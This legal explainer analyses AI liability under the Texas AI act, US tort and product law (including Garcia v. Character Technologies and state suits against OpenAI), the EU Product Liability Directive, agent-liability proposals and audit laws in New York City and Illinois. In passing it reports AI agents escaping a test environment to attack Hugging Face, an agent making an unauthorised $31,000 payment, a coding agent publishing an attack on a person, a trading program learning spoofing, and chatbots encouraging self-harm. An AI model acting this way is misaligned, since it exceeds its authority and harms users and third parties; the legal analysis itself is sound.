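The US Supreme Court distinguished intent from effect in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts gave military veterans preference for civil service jobs, and more than 98% of its veterans were men. The legislature knew the policy would hurt women, but the Court found no intentional discrimination. Intent required that the state had chosen the policy at least partly "because of" its effect on women, not merely "in spite of" it. That case concerned the Constitution, but a Texas court would probably use a similar test.

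Under this test, companies whose hiring tools produce identical results can differ in liability. One company's tool learned from past hiring decisions, and nobody checked its results by sex. Another company saw the 0.70 figure and kept the tool because it saved money. Neither violates the Texas act on those facts, although the second knew about the disparity. A third company kept the tool because its managers preferred a mostly male workforce, which does violate the act.

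The attorney general would need evidence that distinguishes the third company from the second. An email asking engineers to keep the number of women down would be enough for most courts. Without one, the state could show that managers raised the pass mark after seeing how many women had passed, or added a factor such as career breaks after an engineer explained that it would mostly exclude women. Evidence that the company rejected an equally accurate version with a smaller gap between men and women, then lied about why, would also help. In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), the Supreme Court told judges to look for this kind of circumstantial evidence, including suspicious timing and departures from normal procedure.

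The investigation could fail before it reaches any of this. The complaint website is for consumers, and the act's definition of "consumer" excludes people acting "in a commercial or employment context". A company could argue that a job applicant is not a consumer, so her complaint cannot trigger an investigative demand under the act. The Texas Attorney General's *Here's what you need to know before you file a complaint* invites complaints about AI systems through a privacy form, but does not settle whether job applicants count as consumers.

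The size of the penalty is also uncertain. If a court treats the deployment of the system as one violation and considers it incurable, the company owes at most $200,000 plus any daily penalties. At the men's pass rate, 180 more women would have passed. If the court counted each of them as a separate violation, the minimum would be $14.4 million. The lower figure fits the act better, because the act forbids deploying a system with bad intent.

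### Whose intent counts as the company's?

A company has no mind, so courts look at the intent of people who work for it. The act doesn't specify whose intent counts. In American civil cases, and in federal criminal ones, a company is usually responsible for what an employee does within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. But for felonies under Texas law, the prosecutor must generally show that the board or a senior manager ordered, committed or recklessly tolerated the crime. A hiring manager's private wish to exclude women would count under the first approach but might not under the Texas felony rule.

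Intent is harder to prove in AI development because many people contribute to one system. Suppose a manager wants to hire fewer women but does not know how the hiring tool works, while an engineer knows that one of its factors excludes women but does not want to exclude them. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury combine what different employees knew and attribute the total to the bank. Courts are much less willing to combine different employees' states of mind to establish intent. The federal appeals court that covers Texas rejected a similar argument in a securities fraud case, *Southland Securities v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004), and looked for an individual official with the guilty state of mind. In the hiring example, the state's best argument would be that the manager had the intent and chose the tool to carry it out, even without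 understanding how it worked.

A prosecutor can sometimes rely on a defendant's deliberate ignorance in place of proof of knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a manufacturer had copied a rival's deep fryer and asked a lawyer to search for patents without mentioning the copying. The Supreme Court treated the manufacturer as if it knew about the patent. Under the Court's test, the defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, so merely failing to investigate is not enough.

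A company that cancels a bias test because it expects a bad result may meet both conditions. It would then only be in the same position as the company that kept its tool to save money, though a jury might wonder why it cancelled the test.

### When nobody meant it

In these cases, a person might have had the forbidden aim. But an AI system can also do something that nobody at the company wanted or expected. For example, a bank might instruct a trading program to make money. Federal law bans "spoofing", which means placing orders that one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders about the market. If the program learns this tactic through trial and error, its designers may not know about it, and a court cannot ask the program what it meant to do.

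Tests of intent depend on evidence of why somebody acted. In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), Yavar Bathaee argues that this evidence may not exist when even a model's designers cannot explain its decisions, and that the more independently a system operates, the less any human's intentions reveal about its conduct. Bathaee proposes a sliding scale. Courts should apply the usual tests of intent if people supervise a system closely and can understand it. If a company gives a poorly understood system a lot of freedom, courts should relax those tests and hold the company responsible more easily, for example for carelessly deploying it. Under intent rules, a company may be safer if it understands less about its own system, and the sliding scale would remove that advantage. It would also make companies argue about how transparent their systems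 are, which experts often disagree about.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin go further in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They think the law should stop looking for the intentions of AI systems and hold the people and companies that design and use them to objective standards. A company that replaces an employee with software should not owe a lighter duty of care as a result. Courts would mostly judge whether the company had taken reasonable steps to reduce the risk. Texas dropped that kind of duty in March 2025. Such a duty would leave courts to decide how much care was enough for a technology they may not understand.

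Some AI systems write out their reasoning before they act, and that text may include a plan to break a rule. In Texas, the plan would not by itself prove the required intent, because the prohibitions apply to the intent of a "person". The plan could still become evidence against a company if its staff read it and let the system continue.

Computer-intrusion law raises the same issue outside Texas. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to "intentionally" access a computer without authorization. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student whose program had spread across the early internet and, because of a design mistake, crashed thousands of machines. Morris had not meant to crash them, but the court upheld the conviction because he had meant the program to enter other people's computers, and the law did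 not require intent to cause damage.

A developer whose AI agent breaks into a computer on its own may not have intended even the access. The developer could use that defence when an agent leaves a test environment, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The victim cannot sue for careless programming under the federal act either, because the act bars civil claims for "negligent design" of software, so the victim has to rely on other law, such as tort.

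*Morris* also suggests how a court might read the Texas ban on sexual chat that imitates a child. To violate the ban, a company must "intentionally develop or distribute" a system that engages in such chat. If "intentionally" applies only to developing or distributing the system, a company could violate the ban with a general chatbot that nobody meant to behave that way. If it also applies to the chat, that company would not violate the ban. The act does not settle which reading is correct, though its other prohibitions favour the second.

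### The defence of the Texas approach

Supporters of an intent rule can accept that it misses accidents and careless products. They prefer to leave those harms to existing laws, such as consumer protection, employment and tort law, rather than add a second set of duties for AI. An intent rule also gives honest companies more certainty, because they don't have to guess how much testing is enough.

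The approach may also be more durable. In December 2025, President Trump created a task force to challenge state laws that require bias tests or force companies to alter truthful outputs (Driscoll, 2026, *Texas AI Law at 6 Months*). The Texas act does neither, so the task force has less reason to challenge it than a law like Colorado's.

The claim that the act gives companies certainty is less convincing. An honest company can be fairly sure that it is not violating the discrimination ban, but the act also instructs courts to interpret it broadly, to protect people from "reasonably foreseeable risks". Driscoll expects that courts will have to reconcile that instruction with the rule on disparate impact the first time the developer of a biased system claims it did not intend to discriminate. Older laws also still apply, so the attorney general can take action under another statute against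 a company that violates none of the act's prohibitions.

### Enforcement so far

The attorney general has mostly used those other statutes. According to Driscoll, by 5 June 2026 nobody had been sued or penalized under the act, and no sandbox participants had been announced. No public case under the act has followed.

The state's main alternative is its Deceptive Trade Practices Act, a consumer protection law. Law360's *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $10,000 per violation, or $250,000 if the conduct targeted elderly consumers. Driscoll adds that a violation of this law is easier to prove than intent under the AI act. The attorney general used it in 2024 to settle with Pieces Technologies, a health care AI company, over its claims about accuracy. Hudson Cook reports that the office opened a consumer-law investigation in August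 2025 into two AI developers whose chatbots allegedly posed as mental health professionals.

On 23 October 2026, Attorney General Ken Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The state alleges that ChatGPT encouraged suicide and helped mass shooters while OpenAI marketed it as safe. Those harms are close to the ones covered by the AI act's ban on incitement, but Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) lists only two counts, one for deceptive trade practices and one under a law on children's online safety. Under the AI act, Texas would have had to prove that OpenAI intentionally aimed to encourage self-harm or violence. In this suit, it can instead argue that OpenAI misrepresented the product's safety. OpenAI told Smalley (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, that it continually improves ChatGPT and adds safeguards.

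Texas also wants the court to bar OpenAI from releasing new models in the state until an independent evaluator approves them. That requirement would apply to only one company, but it would be stricter than the yearly impact assessments in Capriglione's first bill, which critics called too costly.

Because only one elected official can enforce the AI act, its enforcement also depends on politics. Paxton was running for the US Senate when he sued OpenAI, and Klibanoff noted that Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI, was funding Paxton's campaign. Texas had taken no action against Musk over Grok. On 3 November voters elected Nathan Johnson, who will be the state's first Democratic attorney general in almost 30 years, as Klibanoff reported in *Nathan Johnson wins Texas attorney general’s office in big upset* (2026). Johnson will inherit the OpenAI case and decide whether to bring the first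 case under the AI act.

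## How does tort law reach harm from software that nobody intended?

A victim who sues in tort rarely has to show that anyone meant the harm. She can argue that a company was careless, which is negligence, or that it sold a defective product, for which American courts often impose strict liability. Judges developed most of these rules case by case, so they can apply them to AI without a new statute.

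### Negligence in four steps

The parents of a woman with epilepsy are suing OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). To win a negligence claim on facts like these, a plaintiff has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

Duty means the law required the defendant to take care to protect the victim. People and companies generally owe reasonable care to anyone their own conduct puts at foreseeable physical risk, but they generally have no duty to rescue a stranger or prevent someone else's crime. A plaintiff will therefore describe a harmful conversation as a risk the developer created, while the developer will describe it as the user's choice.

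Breach means the defendant took less care than a reasonable company would have. Here the parties would argue over whether a careful developer would have made the model refuse to write the schedule, and whether ordinary testing would have exposed the problem. Breaking a safety statute can itself count as a breach, which lawyers call negligence per se.

To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the breach, so the claim fails if the woman would have followed the same schedule from a website. The harm must also be a foreseeable result of the breach. An independent act by somebody else, such as a crime, can break the causal link.

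Damage means a kind of loss that tort law compensates. If an AI system gives a dangerous answer and nobody follows it, nobody has a claim, however careless the developer was.

A plaintiff who proves all this may still not collect the full amount. In most states, the jury reduces the award by the victim's own share of the fault. A user who ignored a clear warning and bears 30% of the fault would get $700,000 for a $1 million loss. Florida, like many states, awards nothing in a negligence case to a plaintiff who bears more than half of the fault.

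### Three kinds of defect

A product liability claim focuses on the product rather than on how carefully the company behaved. The company is liable only if the plaintiff proves that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. American courts recognise defects in manufacturing, design and warnings.

An item has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its own design, like a cracked bottle. The maker is liable even if its quality control was excellent. Such defects are rare in software because every copy is the same, though a corrupted update might qualify. Chatbots complicate this because their output is partly random. If a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000, the bad answer resembles a cracked bottle, but the same model produced the other 99,999, so a court would probably treat the error rate as part of the design.

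A design defect affects every unit. Some courts ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Others weigh its risks against its benefits, and usually want the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have avoided the harm. This test is close to the Hand formula, so "strict" liability for a design is often similar to negligence.

A product has a warning defect if the maker leaves out a warning or instruction about a foreseeable danger. A notice under the chat window that the system makes mistakes may not be enough, because it does not warn parents that the system could encourage a child's suicidal thoughts.

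### Why software fits badly

Strict liability developed for physical goods, and courts have been reluctant to extend it to information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had chosen using an encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be one. A chatbot that identifies mushrooms resembles both the encyclopedia and the software. Companies that sell access by subscription can also argue that they provide a service, to which strict product liability does not normally apply.

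The economic-loss rule is another obstacle. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), ship turbines broke down and damaged only themselves. The US Supreme Court held that the companies chartering the ships could not recover in tort, because contract law already deals with products that fail to work as promised. Most states have some version of this rule. If an AI accounting tool loses a company $1 million, the company will therefore usually have to sue under its contract, whereas a patient injured by a faulty medical program can sue in tort. Most software failures cost only money, which helps explain why there are so few tort precedents.

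The contract may not help much either. Software vendors commonly disclaim warranties and cap damages at what the customer paid over the past year. A business that pays $20 a month for an AI agent might recover only $240 if the agent deletes its customer records. Courts usually enforce these caps between businesses but are much less willing to enforce them against an injured consumer. The caps also may not bind minors, who can cancel many contracts, or bystanders, who never agreed to the terms.

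Plaintiffs must also trace the harm through several parties. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* covers a suit in which a North Carolina couple allege that Google negligently put a dangerous version of its Gemini chatbot on school-issued laptops, and that the chatbot coached their 13-year-old daughter in planning suicide. Google developed the model but a school supplied the laptop, so Google could argue that the school should have restricted the chatbot. An American court can hold both a developer and a deployer responsible, but the plaintiff has to find out what each of them did, and most of the evidence is on their own computers.

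### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

An early test of these rules followed the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida. He had spent months talking to chatbots that play invented characters on the app Character.AI, and he died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims go ahead. At that stage she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so she did not decide whether the app caused the death.

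Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* recounts that the company behind Character.AI argued that software is not a tangible good and that it provided a service. Judge Conway considered what each complaint was about. Courts had refused to treat the contents of a video game or a *Dungeons & Dragons* book as products, but a Florida trial court had treated the Lyft app as one when someone blamed its distracting design for a crash. Conway held that Character.AI was a product where the claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia could therefore sue over the lack of age checks or users' inability to exclude indecent content.

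The line between design and expression is hard to draw for a chatbot. Garcia also objected that the characters stuttered, said "uhm" and insisted that they were real people. Those are design choices, but they consist entirely of words. Nearly any harmful sentence from a chatbot is both expression and a result of its design, so a jury would have had trouble separating the two.

Garcia's negligence claim could not rest on the usual rule about suicide, which puts a duty on hospitals and others who have custody of a person. Conway relied instead on a broader Florida rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others, and can control it, must take precautions. Garcia argued that the risk was foreseeable because Google employees had warned, before the app existed, that people might read too much meaning into a chatbot's text. Google had also refused to release the founders' earlier chatbot,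 citing its safety and fairness policies.

The failure-to-warn claim also survived. Under Florida law, someone who never read the label or already knew the danger cannot blame the harm on an inadequate warning. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the risks, and Conway did not require her to show that she had obeyed warnings in the past.

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred the whole case. Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. But she was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that a language model's output is speech, because the defendants had not explained why words that a model strings together express anything. If a later court decides that the output is speech, claims about what a chatbot said will become much harder to win. Conway did not rule on Section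 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

Google argued that it had only invested in the startup and rented it computing power. Garcia alleged that the underlying model began at Google and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised chips. These allegations were enough for a claim that Google had made a defective component and helped integrate it into the app, and for a claim of aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrong. Conway dismissed only the claim for intentionally inflicting emotional distress. A cloud provider that sells everyone the same standard service would have a better defence.

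No jury heard the case because Character.AI settled, as *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reported in June. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) confirms that Garcia's suit was among those settled. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and its chief executive blamed "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). In Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, the company attributes its failure to high development costs and reports debts of more than $50 million. The lawsuits probably contributed, but the filing is poor evidence that liability alone ruined the company. The bankruptcy does explain why plaintiffs want a solvent defendant such as Google.

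A ruling by one district judge does not bind other courts. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) connects it with earlier decisions that let plaintiffs sue over the design of social media, which makes it look less like an outlier. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, cautions that early wins of this kind may give plaintiffs "false hope". Settlements make it hard to find out who is right, because the families receive money but no appeal court decides whether the software is a product. Even the older social media litigation keeps ending this way. According to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*, Snap settled with two plaintiffs during jury selection, which cut short the second Los Angeles trial.

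### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, almost five months before Texas filed its own suit. The Florida Attorney General's *Office of the Attorney General, State of Florida v. OpenAI Global* (2026) has ten counts. Four are under the state's consumer protection law, one is for fraud, and one is for public nuisance. The other four use the tort rules described above, and their claims are so far only allegations.

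In the negligence count, Florida accuses the defendants of failing to design a safe product, test it adequately and warn of its risks. In the gross negligence count, it also alleges that OpenAI ignored its own scientists and that Altman personally pushed out the model GPT-4o without enough safety review. Florida describes this conduct as a conscious disregard for life because it reserves the right to seek punitive damages on that count.

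In its strict liability claim, Florida alleges that ChatGPT is a product with a defective design under both tests. It argues that ordinary users would not expect a chatbot to suggest self-harm or violence unprompted, and that the risks outweigh the benefits, citing several deaths in Florida and the defendants' statements that AI could cause human extinction. In the warning count, Florida accuses OpenAI of never telling users about these dangers, or about addiction and cognitive decline in teenagers.

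The weakest part of Florida's design claim may be the alternative design it proposes. Florida describes a chatbot without the "harm-causing features" but does not explain how to build one. It also proposes more safety testing, which is a process rather than a design. Age verification, which Florida raises under its consumer protection counts, is a more concrete candidate.

Florida must also show what it lost. Garcia lost a son, whereas the state seeks damages for itself and "its citizens". Courts often refuse to let a state collect for individuals' injuries, so Florida may have to prove its own costs, such as medical care, and connect them to particular conversations. Its consumer protection counts avoid much of this problem, because the state can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation without first calculating anyone's injury.

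Private plaintiffs do not have that problem. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of them, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Cases are harder when a user harmed other people. A woman suing over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's reply that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow of a man killed there has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI. A court that followed Conway would ask whether OpenAI created a foreseeable risk that it could control. The answer may depend on how much the gunman revealed in his chats.

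### Europe's new rules on proof

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, expressly counts software as a product and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and a directive from 1985 still governs older ones.

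Liability is strict, so a claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When judging this, courts must consider a system's ability to keep learning after its release. A manufacturer that controls a product's updates remains liable for defects caused by a later update or by the lack of a security update.

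The directive's greatest help to claimants is in how they prove a case:

1. The claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets.
3. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
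4. Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is typical of that defect.
5. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court presumes it.

The company can rebut each presumption, but a developer with poor records is much worse off than under the ordinary American rule, where a gap in the evidence usually hurts the plaintiff. American plaintiffs can also demand documents, though courts often make them wait until after a ruling on a motion to dismiss like the one in *Garcia*.

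The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. Companies cannot exclude this liability by contract. The directive does not cover purely economic loss or discrimination, so a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool cannot claim compensation under it.

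The EU's new product liability directive may not cover harm caused by bad information, because its preamble states that information is not a product. In *VI v. Krone* (2021), decided under the old directive, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The EU's highest court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is like that newspaper's advice. The comparison is not very convincing, since the AI system that generates the answer is a product under the new directive, but a court will have to decide.

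Each EU country has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. Directives bind governments, so a victim generally cannot rely on one directly against a private company. If a country misses the deadline, its judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows, which may not be far enough to create a new presumption. Anyone bringing a claim in the first months after the deadline therefore needs to check the law of the country concerned.

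The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It covered fault-based claims, including those outside product liability. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume a link between a company's fault and what its system did. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among the EU's legislators, and it formally did so that October. Critics thought the proposal duplicated the new product rules and the AI Act. Axel Voss, who was steering it through the European Parliament, objected that the withdrawal would leave legal uncertainty that benefits large technology companies. The rejected job applicant now depends on national law, which differs between countries.

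### California and Congress

California has made a much smaller change. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes AB 316, a law the governor signed in October 2025. It stops a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a defence in itself. If a property company's AI agent shuts off the heating in an old man's flat, the company cannot defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own. It can still argue that the cold did not cause his illness, that nobody could have foreseen the shutoff or that someone else was to blame. AB 316 creates no new liability, so the plaintiff still has to prove negligence or a defect.

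Two 2025 bills in Congress would move AI developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let victims, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers over defective designs or missing warnings. A deployer that substantially modified a system could be liable as if it were the developer. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would give developers a safe harbour from liability when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools, provided that the developers publish technical information about their models. Each bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

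Some lawyers would rather have no special statute. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that general rules of tort and contract are ready for new technology, and that laws written for one technology tend to become outdated and favour the biggest companies. *Garcia* partly supports this, because a judge applied rules from the 1960s to a chatbot. But the case also shows how slowly such law develops, since the parties settled before any higher court could confirm the result.

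### Who pays for an agent's mistake?

AI agents lengthen the chain of responsibility because they choose their own steps. Yao gives the example of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman had authorized the aim but not the payment, which the agent's developer had probably never imagined.

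Yao proposes that courts first ask how the agent's harmful step relates to the user's plan. If the user controlled every step, the AI was a tool, and ordinary product rules apply. If the user set a goal and the agent chose the means, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, since clients are generally not liable for a contractor's methods. If a person followed the AI's advice, the rules for professionals who rely on consultants apply, and the result depends on whether the system disclosed how uncertain it was. Yao uses the term "drift" for cases where the agent started to pursue an aim that nobody gave it, and would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

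To categorize a case, the court would read the agent's log of its instructions and actions. It would check whether a person had set a goal, whether a chain of steps led from that goal to the harmful step, and whether the agent had permission to take that step. It would also check whether the agent did something risky, such as spending a large sum, without asking first. An incident can change category as it unfolds.

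The proposal includes a standard of care, the "Reasonable Agent". A developer would have to build agents that ask for confirmation before high-risk actions, show their sources and uncertainty, and periodically check that they are still pursuing the user's goal. Whoever controls the logging, developer or deployer, would have to keep records that nobody can secretly alter. A judge can verify whether these features exist without understanding how a neural network works.

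The simpler alternative is to make the developer pay for any harm its agent causes. The table compares the two approaches on Yao's four cases. Its last column assumes the strictest rule, under which the plaintiff does not have to prove a defect.

| Case | Yao's approach | Strict liability for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent agrees to a $31,000 sponsorship | Developer or deployer pays if there was no spending limit or confirmation step; the user shares the blame if he gave blanket authority | Developer pays, if the rule covers money losses |
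| ChatGPT invents court cases and lawyers file them | Developer may be liable if the system presented them as real; lawyers bear most of the blame if it told them to check | Developer pays even if the lawyers ignored a warning, unless the court reduces the award for their fault |
| Companion chatbot drifts into encouraging self-harm | Developer pays for a defective design | Developer pays |
| Coding agent publishes an attack on a man who rejected its code | Developer and operator share the cost, depending on permissions and supervision | Developer pays, even if the operator was reckless |

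The first two cases involve only lost money, so the economic-loss rule is likely to block ordinary product claims. It would likely block Yao's negligence-based approach too, unless the plaintiff found an exception, such as negligent misrepresentation.

In the third case, both approaches hold the developer liable, but Yao's requires an extra step. It relies on an old rule that when employees abandon their work for a "frolic" of their own, they are liable and their employer is not. An AI agent has no money, so the analogy explains why the user escapes liability but not why the developer should pay instead. To hold the developer liable, Yao needs a separate finding of defective design, which a court could make without the frolic rule. Lawyers would also argue over whether a chatbot had gone off on its own or was continuing a role-play that the user had started.

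The approach is more useful in the fourth case. The operator reportedly gave the agent broad freedom to write and publish, and did not review the post. A rule that holds only the developer liable gives operators little reason to supervise their agents. But the man whose reputation suffered should not have to reconstruct the agent's plan before he can collect damages. A court could let him recover from either the developer or the operator, then use the log to divide the damages between them.

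Yao concedes that strict liability compensates victims better when there is no usable log, and that the company most at risk of liability often controls the log. Yao proposes treating missing records as evidence against that company, much as the EU directive does. Yao also admits that nobody has tested the approach against real judgments, and that users may get used to clicking "confirm" without reading. The approach would matter less when a developer runs its own agents, as OpenAI did with the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because there is no separate user to share the blame.

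### What a prudent company does

No list of precautions guarantees that a company will win a negligence case, and under strict liability it may owe damages despite taking all of them. They still make harm less likely and the defence easier. A developer should:

- test for foreseeable misuse and for vulnerable users, including children, before release, and record what it changed as a result;
- investigate warnings from its own staff, because a plaintiff can use an ignored memo to prove knowledge, and refusing to look does not help a company that should have known;
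- compare safer designs, such as age checks, spending limits or a confirmation step, and write down why it rejected any of them;
- warn about specific dangers where the person at risk, or a parent, will see the warning;
- keep reliable logs, monitor incidents and continue to supply safety updates after release.

A deployer did not design the system, but it chooses where to use it and how much freedom to give it. It should:

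- confirm that the developer intended the system for this use, and test it on its own cases;
- limit what an agent can spend, delete or publish without a person's approval;
- train staff to check the output, as the lawyers who filed invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) failed to do before a judge sanctioned them;
- keep its own records, and stop using the system when complaints reveal a danger;
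- get legal advice before it retrains or substantially modifies the system, since in the EU that can make it liable as a manufacturer.

The two parties should agree in their contract who pays which claims and who must carry insurance. This divides the cost between them, but it does not stop an injured stranger from suing either one.

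## What must a company do under a law that requires audits?

What a company must do under an audit law depends on what the auditor has to find out. People use "audit" for four different checks.

| Check | Question it answers | Who carries it out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome test | What results does the system produce? | Independent auditor | New York City's law on hiring tools |
| Compliance audit | Did the firm follow its own plan? | Independent auditor | Illinois's frontier law, from 2028 |
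| Adequacy assessment | Is the plan good enough? | Licensed private body | The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress |
| Conformity assessment | Does the product meet legal requirements before it goes on sale? | Often the developer itself, sometimes an outside body | The EU's AI Act, from December 2027 |

Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. A compliance auditor would look for records that the test took place before release. Someone judging adequacy would ask whether the test was hard enough to reveal the danger. An outcome test would measure how often the model gave usable help. The developer could pass the compliance audit and fail the other two checks.

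### Measuring results in New York City

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor cannot have helped to build, sell or use the tool, and cannot have a significant financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

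The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the rate of the most selected group to get an impact ratio. If the tool produces scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median as its rate.

Ratios for combinations of sex and race can reveal a gap that the separate ratios don't show. Suppose equal numbers of white men, Black men, white women and Black women apply, and a tool selects 60% of the Black men and white women but 40% of the white men and Black women. The overall rate is then 50% for men, women, white applicants and Black applicants, so the ratios for sex and for race are both 1.0. But the ratio for Black women is 40 divided by 60, or 0.67.

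The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts separately.

The law sets no minimum ratio. In the earlier hiring example, the tool passed women at 0.70 times the rate of men. The company could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although a rejected woman could cite the figure in a discrimination suit. The auditor does not have to test for bias by age or disability, or find out whether the tool picks good employees.

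The law applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the tool's output is the only factor in the decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules a human conclusion. An employer therefore needs no audit if it decides that its recruiters give the tool's score no more weight than the interview, which helps explain why few employers have published an audit.

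### Checking a developer against its own plan in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as part of a shift from developers' own documents towards independent verification.

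The audit duty covers developers that have trained a frontier model and, together with their affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic reports on new models and report serious incidents, but they don't need an auditor, and neither does a company that only uses someone else's model.

From 1 January 2028, each covered developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The text that the Illinois General Assembly passed lists ten topics for the framework, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using its models internally. The text defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage,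 in one incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by helping to make certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

The developer must hire an auditor every year from the same date, or from 90 days after it first crosses the revenue threshold if that is later. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028 or even 2029.

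#### Who can be the auditor, and what can they see?

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The auditor also does not need a state licence.

The auditor must have shown competence and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins expect few candidates to qualify at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or enough independence. They suggest developers also consider firms that audit cybersecurity.

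The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, make no copies and limit note-taking. These restrictions help prevent leaks, but they could make it hard for an auditor to compare documents or recheck a finding later.

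#### What goes into the report, and who reads it?

The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's section on frameworks, transparency and risk reporting;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommended improvements;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have enough power to carry out the framework;
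- the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed;
- the names of the people involved, any conflicts of interest and the lead auditor's signature.

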